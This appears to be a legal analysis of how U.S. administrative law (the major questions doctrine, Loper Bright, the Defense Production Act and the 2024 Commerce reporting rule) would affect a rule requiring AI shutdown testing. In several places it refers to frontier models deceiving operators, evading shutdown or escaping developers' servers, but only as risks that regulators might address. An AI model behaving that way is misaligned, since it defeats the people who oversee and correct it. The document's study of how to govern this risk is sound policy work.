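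In the final repeal, the EPA argued that the provision on vehicle emissions covers pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, not through changes to the global climate. It also argued that Congress would have had to clearly grant a power as large as regulating emissions to limit climate change, and that American vehicle standards would make too little difference to the climate to matter. The EPA had proposed in 2025 to dispute the science as well, but it did not base the final repeal on a claim that climate change is harmless.

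Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit within days. Their main authority is *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court held 5–4 that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act. The majority distinguished the tobacco decision, partly because the EPA would be limiting emissions, not banning a product. The signs of a major question identified in *West Virginia* also fit vehicle standards less well than the Clean Power Plan. Regulating exhaust is among the EPA's oldest jobs, and it had set greenhouse gas standards for vehicles since 2010. But the very large costs favour the agency, as does the fact that Congress has never passed a general law to limit carbon emissions. The challengers have the stronger precedent, but all five justices in the 2007 majority have left the Court, while three of the four dissenters remain.

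The EPA's choice of a legal reason over a factual one could bind later administrations. If the EPA had found the risk to be small, a later administration could have reversed that finding by meeting the requirements of Fox. But if the courts agree that the agency lacks the power, no later administration can restore the standards unless Congress changes the law. An administration that disliked the example rule could also argue that the agency lacked the power to issue it, without having to argue that loss of control was unlikely. Courts now decide for themselves what a statute means, however, so they could reject that argument.

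### Three ways to regulate loss of control

Suppose an agency relies on an old product safety statute that mentions neither software nor AI. It could issue the example rule. It could instead only require developers to report the results of tests they already run, or it could go further and forbid them to release a frontier model without a licence.

| | Reporting duty | Example rule | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
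| Economic weight | Small | $1 billion a year, on a few companies | Power to keep leading products off the market |
| Novelty under an old statute | Modest, since agencies often collect information | Considerable | Very great |
| Inaction by Congress | Weak evidence | Some evidence | Stronger evidence |
| Likely result | Probably survives | Uncertain | Probably fails |

Ten years of compliance with the example rule would cost about $10 billion, compared with nearly $50 billion at stake in the eviction case and $430 billion in the student loan case. The rule would bind a handful of companies, whereas OSHA's vaccine rule covered 84 million workers. As under the EPA's traditional approach, each developer could comply by taking steps with its own models.

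Developers would ask the court to consider how much power the agency is claiming, not how much the rule would cost them. They would argue that an agency that may require a working shutdown procedure may also decide that no procedure is good enough, and so stop a model from running at all. Roberts reasoned this way about coal plants. The agency could weaken the argument by stating in the rule that it claims no power to block a release, but this would help only partly, because courts look at what the agency's reading of the statute would permit.

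Developers would also cite AI safety bills that Congress has not passed. These are weaker evidence than the carbon bills were, because Congress considered and rejected carbon trading many times over many years, while a pending bill shows only that Congress has not decided. The argument against licensing would be strongest if Congress had debated a licensing bill and voted it down.

The reporting duty is the most likely to survive a legal challenge because it leaves developers free to build and release what they like. A court could still strike it down on an ordinary reading of the statute, without using the major questions doctrine, for example if the statute allowed the agency to collect information only about products already on sale.

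To show a significant risk, or to convince OIRA that the rule is worth its cost, the agency would stress that the catastrophe could kill a million people. But developers could quote the same passage as proof that the subject has vast political significance, much as Roberts quoted the government's claims about tariffs. The agency's best reply is that the doctrine concerns the size of the power it claims, not the size of the danger. A rule can be modest even if it addresses a deadly risk, as a smoke alarm requirement does.

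Congress could remove most of the difficulty with one sentence authorizing the agency to "require developers of AI models to test for loss of control and maintain a means of shutting them down", which would satisfy even Gorsuch. A power to "regulate AI as necessary for public safety" would probably support the example rule, but might not support licensing. Gorsuch would want the text to mention licensing or something equally specific. Barrett might accept less if, for example, Congress had also provided staff to review models before release.

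### Who should decide about new hazards

Gorsuch makes the fullest case for the doctrine. He argues that the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress, where a law needs broad support to pass and therefore tends to last. He also argues that if a court wrongly reads a statute to give the president a power, Congress can take it back only by passing a new law, which the president will probably veto. Congress would not face that obstacle in granting a power that a court had wrongly denied.

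Supporters of AI regulation also have reasons to take the doctrine seriously. A statute broad enough to let one administration license frontier models might let the next favour certain developers or ban a useful technology. The October 2025 White House memo also gives officials a fast way to repeal rules with doubtful legal authority.

The case against the doctrine is strongest for hazards that Congress did not foresee. Any rule that addresses a new danger under an old statute will be a new use of that statute, so a court that treats novelty as a warning sign will be most suspicious of rules against the newest dangers. In 50 years OSHA had never issued a rule like the vaccine mandate, but it had not faced a comparable pandemic either. Congress had tried to provide for unforeseen dangers by writing "new hazards" into the statute, but the Supreme Court still blocked the mandate.

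Gorsuch's comparison of the two kinds of mistake also leaves out what happens while Congress deliberates. After the tobacco decision, Congress took nine years to give the FDA the power it had claimed. Smoking killed hundreds of thousands of Americans a year during that time, but the country could still adopt the policy afterwards. A loss of control that killed a million people might come before Congress acted, and no later statute could reverse it. This is a good reason for Congress to legislate early, but a weaker one for judges to find powers in old statutes. Judges would have to decide which predicted catastrophes deserve an exception to the doctrine, and every agency would say that its own did.

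## Loper Bright and the end of Chevron deference

Most disputes over an agency's power are too small for the major questions doctrine. In these disputes, courts deferred to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes under the Chevron doctrine until the U.S. Supreme Court ended the practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges still defer to agencies on facts, predictions and the choices that Congress has left to them. A court reviewing the example rule would therefore give little weight to the agency's reading of "product", but a good deal of weight to its evidence that a model could evade shutdown.

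### How Chevron worked

The doctrine takes its name from a 1984 case about the Clean Air Act, which required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution. The EPA let states treat a whole plant as one source, as if it sat under a bubble. An owner could avoid the permit for a dirtier piece of equipment by cutting emissions elsewhere in the plant. Environmentalists thought each piece of equipment should count as a separate source.

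The Supreme Court upheld the EPA's reading using a two-step test. A court first asked whether Congress had directly settled the question. If it had, the court applied Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if the judges preferred another.

*What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (Bullock 2024) describes a simpler case. Congress let the Energy Department set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and the department applied them to motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers objected that a motor above one horsepower is not small. The court found the word ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the department won. Today a judge would have to decide how powerful a "small" motor can be instead of deferring to the department.

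Chevron also let a new administration reverse the old one's interpretation of a statute without any change in the law, because courts deferred to an agency's latest reading as long as it was reasonable.

### The herring boats

*Loper Bright* began as a dispute over who pays for observers on fishing boats. A 1976 law lets regulators require boats to carry observers who collect data for conservation. Congress expressly made three groups of boats pay for them, and capped the fees for two of those groups at 2% or 3% of the value of the catch. The law has no such provision for Atlantic herring boats. In 2020 the National Marine Fisheries Service required herring boats to hire observers for some trips at their own expense. The agency estimated that this would cost up to $710 a day and reduce an owner's annual returns by up to 20%.

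Two groups of family businesses sued and lost in separate appeals courts. The D.C. Circuit found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the agency. One judge dissented, arguing that Congress would not have specified who else must pay if the agency already had the power to charge everyone.

The Supreme Court agreed to decide only whether to keep Chevron. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, relied on the APA, under which the reviewing court "shall decide all relevant questions of law". The same section requires courts to defer to agencies on policy and facts, but not on legal questions. Roberts also rejected the assumption that Congress wants agencies to resolve ambiguities, since Congress may have left a gap by accident or never thought about the question. When no agency is involved, judges resolve an ambiguity by looking for the best reading. Roberts thought they should do the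 same when one is, and that any other reading "is not permissible".

He also thought Chevron was unworkable, because judges had never agreed on how unclear a statute must be before they defer. The Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under Chevron since 2016. Earlier decisions that upheld particular rules under the doctrine remain binding, and the change in method alone is not grounds for reopening them.

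The justices sent the herring cases back to the lower courts without deciding who must pay for the observers. In July 2025 a trial judge in Rhode Island upheld the observer rule again, this time without deferring to the agency.

### Kagan's warning about AI

Justice Kagan answered in dissent that the APA does not tell courts how closely to review an agency's reading of a statute, and that a judge who asks whether that reading is reasonable is still deciding a question of law. Roberts conceded that the text does not expressly require judges to decide what a statute means without deferring to the agency, but thought this was too obvious to need stating when Congress passed the APA in 1946. The text seems to leave the matter open, so the dispute is mostly about what courts did before the APA, and their practice was inconsistent.

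Kagan's stronger argument is about competence. She asked when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein", what makes one population of squirrels "distinct" from another, and how much aircraft noise is compatible with the "natural quiet" of the Grand Canyon. Answering these questions takes scientific knowledge or a choice between competing goals, so a dictionary is not enough. She thought Congress would rather leave them to an agency, which has experts and answers to an elected president. She also asked, "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?", and predicted that judges would now play a commanding role in every field of regulation.

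Roberts replied that courts have always handled technical statutes, with help from the parties and from the agency's own explanation. That is a good answer for a word like "product", since a machine-learning expert has no special insight into what Congress meant by it, but a weaker one for a phrase like "capable of evading human control". If Congress put that phrase in a statute without saying who should define it, a judge might have to decide whether a model qualifies when it evades control in one test out of 50.

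Kagan also cited research finding that judges agreed with one another more often under Chevron and divided less along party lines. Without Chevron, whether a court upholds an AI rule may depend more on which judges hear the case.

### What agencies keep

Congress can still give an agency discretion, and courts must respect that choice. Roberts noted that statutes often do this by expressly leaving a term for the agency to define, or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". As an example of the first, he cited a nuclear safety law that requires companies to report a defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations" of the NRC. The court decides how far the discretion extends, then checks that the agency stayed within it and reasoned soundly.

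Flexible statutory terms give agencies discretion but also impose duties on them. Roberts's examples included the term "appropriate" in the power plant provision from *Michigan v. EPA*, which required the EPA to consider cost.

An agency's reading of a statute can also persuade a judge without binding one. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.*, a 1944 decision that is still good law, the weight of that reading depends on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is. It may carry more weight if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the law, or if it rests on facts the agency knows well. An agency that first applied a 1970s product safety law to AI in 2027 could not claim that its interpretation was early or long-standing. Its strongest argument would be a careful explanation, perhaps with evidence that customers buy and install AI models much as they do other products.

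Courts defer much more to agencies' findings of fact and predictions, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) illustrates. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. The board's environmental study ran to more than 3,600 pages but did not fully analyse the extra drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The D.C. Circuit threw out the approval. All eight participating justices voted to reverse, three on narrower grounds.

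NEPA requires a "detailed" statement. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, treated the meaning of "detailed" as a legal question for courts and the choice of which details to include as a factual matter for the agency. He wrote that courts should accept such choices if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), objects that the Court could as easily have treated the whole dispute as a question of law, and that it spent only a few sentences explaining why it did not. Before 2024 this classification mattered less because courts deferred to agencies either way. Now it can decide the case, and judges have little guidance on how to make it. *Seven County v. Eagle County*, from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that favours limited government,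 is more approving and suggests that the justices were correcting lower courts that had added requirements NEPA does not contain. The result may be right for NEPA even if the reasoning gives judges too much freedom elsewhere.

Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) argues that the Supreme Court's decision in the case of that name went beyond precedent by extending substantial deference to nearly every choice in an environmental study. An AI agency should not count on quite as much deference for a safety rule, which would face ordinary review under *State Farm*.

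### Where appeals courts have drawn the line

Appeals courts have begun to distinguish statutes that delegate authority to an agency from statutes that are only ambiguous. In September 2024, the Fifth Circuit found a delegation in a case about overtime pay. Federal law exempts executives and professionals from overtime and authorizes the Labor Secretary to define and delimit those terms. An employer argued that the exemption depends on a worker's duties, so the Secretary could not also require a minimum salary. The court upheld the requirement because Congress had expressly authorized the Secretary to define the terms, and because pay is a reasonable sign of a worker's status.

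In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic. The rules depended on classifying broadband as a "telecommunications service" rather than an "information service". Under Chevron, the D.C. Circuit had accepted the telecommunications classification in 2016 and the information classification in 2019, after the administration changed. The Sixth Circuit instead interpreted the statute's definitions itself, and concluded that broadband is an information service and that the FCC had no power to classify it otherwise.

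Later that month the Eleventh Circuit rejected an FCC rule on robocalls, even though Congress had delegated power to the agency. Congress had required callers to get "prior express consent" and told the FCC to implement the requirement. Under the rule, a consumer could consent to only one company at a time, and only to calls related to the website where they gave consent. The court held that consent already had an ordinary legal meaning, and that the power to implement the requirement did not let the FCC add to it.

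The Labor Department won because Congress had told it to define "executive". Vagueness does not explain these results, since "executive" is hardly clearer than "telecommunications service". An AI statute that let an agency define "frontier model" would put the agency in a similar position to the Labor Department's. If Congress defined the term itself and told the agency only to implement the law, the agency's position would be closer to the FCC's in the robocall case.

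### Law and fact in the example rule

A court reviewing the example rule would have to separate questions that the agency might prefer to run together.

| Question | Who has the main say |
|---|---|
| Is a frontier model a "product"? | The court |
| Can a practice be "likely" to cause injury if the chance is 1 in 1,000? | The court |
| Is a yearly shutdown test "appropriate"? | The agency, if the statute gives it that choice |
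| Can current models evade shutdown, and how often? | The agency, if it has evidence |
| Is the annual risk nearer 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000? | The agency, if it explains its judgement |

The word "product" in a statute might not cover an AI model. The Consumer Product Safety Act, for instance, covers an "article" that companies make or distribute for consumers to use, and a judge might doubt that a model running on its developer's servers is an article. An unreleased model that only the developer's staff can use would be even harder to fit within the Act, though it could be more dangerous. "Technology" describes a model more naturally, but a statute that uses that word might restrict only where technology goes, not how developers test it.

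The Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair practices extends beyond physical goods, but since 1994 a practice has been unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, among other conditions. The commission once argued that a small chance of a large injury could be enough. Even while Chevron was in force, the Eleventh Circuit thought this reading unreasonable in a 2016 preliminary ruling about a medical laboratory's data security. The court reasoned that "likely" does not naturally describe something with a low likelihood.

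That ruling could defeat the example rule. A court might accept the agency's finding that the annual risk is 1 in 1,000, but still rule against it by deciding that 1 in 1,000 is not "likely". A statute that used "endanger" would be better for the agency, because Judge Wright reasoned in *Ethyl* that the required probability falls as the harm grows.

The agency has much more latitude in deciding whether a model is likely to evade shutdown. It could rely on test results, the break-ins of 2026 and expert testimony. A judge should accept a reasonable finding even if he or she would have weighed that evidence differently. *Baltimore Gas*, the nuclear waste decision, supports particular deference to an agency's predictions at the frontiers of science.

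Some questions mix law and fact. In 1944 the Supreme Court deferred to the labour board's decision that newsboys were "employees", which depended both on what the word means and on how newsboys worked. Roberts distinguished such cases from pure questions of law, but added that courts had not deferred consistently even in them. Kagan doubted that the majority would allow much deference on mixed questions. If a statute covered models that pose an "unreasonable risk", developers disputing its application to a particular model would argue that the dispute was about the meaning of "unreasonable", and the agency would argue that it was about the evidence. Congress could avoid much of this argument by specifying who decides whether a risk is unreasonable.

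### New companies and old rules

Even a rule that survives its first lawsuit may face others years later. The default deadline for suing the federal government is six years. In *Corner Post, Inc. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the period for an APA claim starts when a rule injures the particular plaintiff, not when the agency issues it.

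Corner Post, a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018, challenged a 2011 Federal Reserve rule that let banks charge shops up to 21 cents, plus 0.05% of the price, on each debit card sale. The government argued that the six-year deadline to sue had passed in 2017. Justice Barrett wrote that Corner Post could not have sued before the rule harmed it, so the six years did not start until after it opened.

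*Last But Not Least*, an analysis by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, notes that the decision and *Loper Bright* together let new businesses challenge rules that are decades old. For example, the D.C. Circuit upheld the debit card rule in 2014 as a generally reasonable reading of the statute. In August 2025, a trial judge in North Dakota read the statute for himself and ruled against the rule, but put his ruling on hold pending appeal.

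If the example rule took effect in 2027, developers already subject to it would have until 2033 to sue. A company that trained its first frontier model in 2035 could sue as late as 2041, and established developers that had missed their own deadline could support its case. New companies enter the AI industry often, so the rule might never be entirely safe from challenge. Congress could reduce the problem by measuring the deadline from the date the agency issues the rule, as it has in many other statutes. Even then, if the agency tried to enforce the rule against a developer, the developer could generally argue that the agency lacked authority to issue it.

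### How this differs from the major questions doctrine

*Loper Bright* applies to every dispute over what a regulatory statute means and favours neither side, whereas the major questions doctrine applies only to claims of vast power and counts against the agency. If a judge finds the agency's reading of "product" slightly less convincing than the developers', the agency now loses, though it could have won under Chevron. If the judge finds the agency's reading slightly more convincing, the agency wins under *Loper Bright* but could still lose under the major questions doctrine, at least in Justice Gorsuch's strict version. In Justice Barrett's version the two inquiries are nearly the same, because the importance of the power is part of the context that a judge uses to find the best reading.

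Courts would probably review a reporting duty under an old statute using *Loper Bright* alone, but they would probably apply the major questions doctrine to a licensing scheme, as the Supreme Court did to the Clean Power Plan in *West Virginia*. The end of Chevron changed little for schemes as large as this, because courts had already stopped deferring to agencies on questions of great economic and political significance. The example rule lies between the two, so its defenders would have to prepare for both arguments.

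### Does the end of Chevron cripple AI regulation?

*How the U.S. Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence After the Chevron Ruling* (2024), an article from the New Lines Institute, a foreign policy think tank, calls the decision's effect on agencies significant and urgent. It argues that Congress does not know enough about AI to write clear and comprehensive laws, so judges who no longer have to defer to agencies will probably end up reviewing AI rules. Bullock, writing before the decision, thought that ending deference might hurt AI regulation more than regulation in other fields, because AI changes quickly and surprises even its makers, and agencies would often have to regulate it under statutes written by legislators who could not have imagined it. He expected fewer and less aggressive rules, and noted that people who favor light regulation would welcome this.

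JD Supra's *The Loper Decision & Future of AI Regulation* takes the calmer view that agencies keep the powers Congress has delegated to them and still benefit from their reasoned findings of fact. FedScoop quoted a Mercatus Center researcher who thought a 2020 statute supported the government's AI Safety Institute, although the statute did not name it. This example is only limited reassurance, because an institute that publishes research and guidance is easier to defend than a rule that binds companies.

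The pessimists are mostly right about old statutes. An agency that had to stretch a word like "product" or "unfair" to reach frontier models lost a real advantage in the lower courts, which had kept applying Chevron after the Supreme Court stopped. The pessimists are less convincing about new statutes, because Congress can tell the Commerce Department to define "frontier model", as Bullock suggests, without knowing enough about AI to write the definition itself. Congress would still have to pass such a law and give the department enough guidance to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine.

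## The 2024 proposed reporting rule for advanced AI

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed requiring developers of the largest AI models and owners of the largest computing clusters to report to it regularly. It based the rule on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. The rule never became final and no court reviewed it, but in drafting it the bureau had to decide which companies to cover and which statutory language allowed it to ask about AI safety.

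### Who would have reported, and what

The proposal, as it appeared in the Federal Register (2024), covered American companies, other organisations and individuals that did either of two things, or planned to within six months:

- train an AI model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations
- acquire, build or come to possess a computing cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second for AI training, with its machines linked at more than 300 gigabits a second

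A cluster at the second threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the first in about 12 days. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. Almost every model then in use fell below the training threshold.

Each quarter, a covered company would email the bureau a notice of its activities and its plans for the next six months. The bureau would send back questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop sending notices.

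The questions had to cover the company's training activities, who owned its model weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds), and its protections against theft and tampering. They also had to cover the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models. The bureau could add other topics.

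It estimated the total burden on the companies at 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. At an assumed $200 an hour, the total would be $1 million a year, a thousandth of the cost of the example rule. If each life is valued at $13 million, the reports would break even by reducing the annual probability of the million-death catastrophe by 1 in 13 million. Even at the experts' lowest estimate of that probability, the reports would have to remove only about 8% of the risk.

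But reports reduce a risk only if somebody acts on them, and the proposed rule would not give the bureau power to act. A company would have to report the results of any safety tests it ran, but the rule would not require it to run tests or prevent it from releasing a model because of the results. The proposal therefore resembles the reporting part of the example rule, without the required testing or the shutdown procedure.

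### How loss of control entered the rule

President Biden had ordered this data collection in *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which he signed on October 30, 2023. The order applies to "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and permitting the "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards to block the dangerous uses.

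The bureau copied this definition, including its reference to loss of control, into the text of a proposed federal regulation. Until the government issued guidance on testing, Biden also wanted developers to report any tests of whether a model could replicate itself or spread.

The definition would have mattered less than it seems to, because a company's duty to notify the bureau would have depended only on computing power. Nobody would have had to show that a particular model could deceive its operators. The bureau could have applied the rule without arguing over what counts as evading control or estimating the chance of a catastrophe. But computing power is a crude measure of danger. A developer that trained a deceptive model with slightly fewer operations than the threshold would have had nothing to report unless it also had a large enough cluster.

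The bureau's explanation for the rule also did not directly address loss of control. It gave four reasons for wanting the information: to make sure that military suppliers could get advanced models, to check that those models were reliable, to protect them from cyberattack, and to prepare for their misuse by foreign adversaries or terrorists. It mentioned self-replication tests only under the last of these. A model's escape from its own developer fits better under reliability, where the bureau wrote about accidents involving products that contain AI, because it is not a case of foreign misuse. Courts uphold a rule only on the reasons the agency gave, so the bureau would have been wise to add a paragraph on loss of control to the final version.

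### The power to survey industry

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the government could get what it needed from private industry in wartime. Section 705, codified as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the President require reports from any person "as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforce or administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added that the power covers collecting information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Presidents have delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which used it in January 2024 to send AI developers a mandatory one-time survey.

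The section sets no threshold of harm, so an agency can use it without finding a significant risk, or any risk at all. But before the government uses the power, a competent authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible for a frontier developer, but its executives would take the prison term seriously.

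The government must keep a company's information confidential if the company asks, unless the President decides that secrecy would harm the national defense. This would probably make companies more candid. But an agency that later wanted to issue the example rule would need evidence it could publish for comment and show to a judge, and it might not be able to use the most alarming reports it had received.

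### Does defense readiness cover safety testing?

The bureau argued that makers of aircraft, surveillance equipment and security software were already building AI into their products, and that an unreliable model could injure or kill people who depended on those products. It concluded that the government needed to know how developers had tested their models before the military relied on them.

Charlie Bullock made the fullest legal case for the rule in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024). He concedes that the government has mostly used section 705 for one-off studies of particular industries, including a study of AI in 1994, but he finds nothing in the Act that forbids continuous reporting. Congress has also widened the Act's definition of "national defense" to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and presidents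 of both parties have used the Act for civilian purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas during its energy crisis of 2000–2001. Bullock quotes the former judge James Baker, who wrote that section 705 "is clearly written and the authority it presents is strong", but who also expected controversy if the government used it on AI companies. Baker's CSET paper, *A DPA for the 21st Century*, describes the Act as one of the most important potential tools for governing AI.

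Opponents thought that the bureau was using a supply law to regulate. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) urged it to withdraw the rule, arguing that AI was not an emergency and that the reporting duty would continue indefinitely. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues from the Act's text that the President may collect only information he needs to administer it, and that its purpose is to keep critical goods available, whereas AI is not in short supply. She cites a D.C. Circuit decision on a different statute as requiring a clear "nexus" between a presidential order and the purposes of the law behind it, and she thinks that speculative future threats do not supply one. She adds that a court might apply the major questions doctrine and look for clear authorization.

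Mehra is right that the President's discretion has to serve the Act, but her evidence that Biden's use of it did not is weaker. The passages she quotes about bias, disinformation and labelling AI content come from the opening sections of his order, which set out general policy. The section that created the reporting duty refers instead to the national defense and critical infrastructure. The major questions argument also looks weak, because the duty would take 15 companies 5,000 hours a year. She suggests that compliance could delay products and be expensive, but gives no figure.

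Mehra's better point is that the information seemed likely to serve future regulation more than military supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security lent this some support when it announced the proposal. It called the information vital for ensuring that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability", which sounds more like a safety regulator's job than a survey of industry. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, want much stricter regulation than Mehra does, but they agree with her that the Act is for increasing supply, not setting safety rules. They think the Act might support AI regulation, but they consider the risk of losing in court too high to depend on it.

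The answer probably depends on what the bureau asks. A question about whether a model is reliable enough for a weapons supplier to use plainly concerns industry's capacity to support defense. A question about whether an unreleased model might escape from its developer's servers is less closely related to that capacity, unless the danger to power grids and communications makes it a matter of critical infrastructure protection. Congress included that protection in the definition of national defense, but the bureau left out the sentence that mentions it when quoting the definition, and so omitted perhaps its best argument for asking about loss of control.

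Developers could also have invoked the limits in section 705. They might have argued that the scope of the inquiry was undefined if the bureau could ask about anything related to safety, and that they already gave the government safety information voluntarily. But as Bullock describes those arrangements, companies choose what to share and when, so the data may not be adequate.

### What the commenters wanted

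The companies most likely to be covered did not make these arguments. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of four times, more time to answer questions, and better security for the answers. OpenAI wanted the bureau to collect only standardised information relevant to national security. Neither objected to mandatory reporting in principle. The software industry association SIIA (2024) accepted the bureau's role but objected to the quarterly schedule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for clearer instructions on points such as whether a company must keep reporting the same cluster. It also asked for an exemption from freedom of information requests.

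Safety groups mostly supported the rule. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* praised the process as well designed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, wanted the rule to go further. Its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024) recommended fuller reporting on tests and safety practices, a confidential channel for workers at AI companies and a registry of large collections of chips.

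Bullock concluded from the companies' mild comments that a lawsuit was unlikely. That prediction was reasonable, but it is weak evidence about whether the rule was lawful, because a company that was already sharing information and wanted good relations with the government had little reason to sue over a few weeks of paperwork. A company would have much more reason to challenge the example rule, which would cost the industry $1 billion a year.

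### After the order was revoked

Bullock had also warned that a new administration might scrap the rule. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, and no final rule followed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2026 executive order that also singles out the most advanced models but relies on voluntary oversight and does not require licences or approval before release.

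Trump did not have to rebut the bureau's evidence or show that AI was safe, because the rule had never taken effect. If the bureau had finalized it in 2024, repealing it would normally have required notice and comment, and an explanation that could survive review under State Farm and Fox. The revocation also left section 705 unchanged, so a later president could propose the same rule again, starting from the 2024 text.

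That president would need the Act to be in force. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, gave September 2026 as the end of its latest extension. The following month, the administration planned to use the Act to raise fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. By its own wording, section 705 continues for two years after the rest of the Act lapses. Even so, a permanent reporting system would depend on a law that Congress has to keep renewing.

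The dispute that Rozenshtein describes has made it harder to argue that the Act has nothing to do with AI. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use a far stronger part of the Act to make Anthropic supply its models on the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. If the government demands a model because it is important to defense, it has an obvious reason to ask whether the model is reliable. But Rozenshtein cautions that not every demand is lawful just because the Act covers AI. The episode should also worry anyone who hopes to base safety regulation on the Act, because Congress wrote it to help the government get products, and an administration could use it to get products with fewer restrictions.

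### Other statutes for the example rule

The power to require reports does not include the power to order safety tests or a shutdown procedure, so the example rule would need another source of authority. Mark and Scher argue that no existing agency can restrict frontier AI in general, as opposed to its use in particular products such as aircraft or medical devices. One possible source is the Export Control Reform Act, which the Commerce Department used against two AI models in June 2026. The most likely others are statutes on workplaces, consumer products and unfair business practices.

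| Statute | Operative words | Threshold of harm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Reports "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act | None | Reaches information only |
| Workplace safety statute | "Reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe employment | Significant risk to workers | The danger is mostly to the public |
| Consumer Product Safety Act | "Unreasonable risk of injury" | Risk weighed against cost | A model may not be a consumer product |
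| Federal Trade Commission Act | "Likely to cause substantial injury to consumers" | Likely and substantial injury | A rare catastrophe may not be "likely" |

Under the workplace statute, OSHA could issue a standard, for which it would have to find a significant risk, or cite a single employer under the general duty clause, which covers recognised hazards that are "likely to cause death or serious physical harm" to employees. OSHA has applied that clause to unusual dangers. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit upheld a citation against SeaWorld, the marine park company, after a killer whale drowned a trainer. The whale might resemble an AI system that turned on its operators, except that it had already killed someone and it threatened the people who worked beside it. An escaped model would threaten everyone, and OSHA's vaccine-or-test rule failed because it addressed that kind of general risk.

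The Consumer Product Safety Act has the most suitable threshold. A safety standard must be reasonably necessary to prevent or reduce an "unreasonable risk of injury", and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can consider the severity of the harm as well as its probability. The commission must also find that the benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs and that no less burdensome requirement would be enough. The example rule could pass at the high estimate, with benefits of up to $13 billion a year against $1 billion in costs. But the commission would have to defend that estimate, and in 1983 the Fifth Circuit threw out the commission's ban on a type of foam insulation partly because the commission had based a precise cancer estimate on a single rat experiment. If developers followed an adequate voluntary standard, the commission would have to rely on that instead of its own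 rule. It would also have to persuade a judge that an AI model is a consumer product.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the broadest jurisdiction of the three agencies. It can forbid a practice as unfair if the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. People could not reasonably avoid injury from an escaped AI system. It is harder to show that such an injury is likely, because the Eleventh Circuit has doubted that a small chance of a large injury meets that standard. To issue a general rule, the FTC must also have reason to believe that the unfair practice is prevalent. It could define the practice as releasing models without adequate tests, which may be common even though the catastrophe has never happened.

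The FTC has already subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026), and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

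These demands could give the government much of the information that the 2024 rule would have collected, without a rulemaking. But they go only to the companies officials choose, and officials can stop making them at any time. If the FTC found a violation, it could negotiate a settlement requiring one company to test its models, but that company's competitors would be free to do less.

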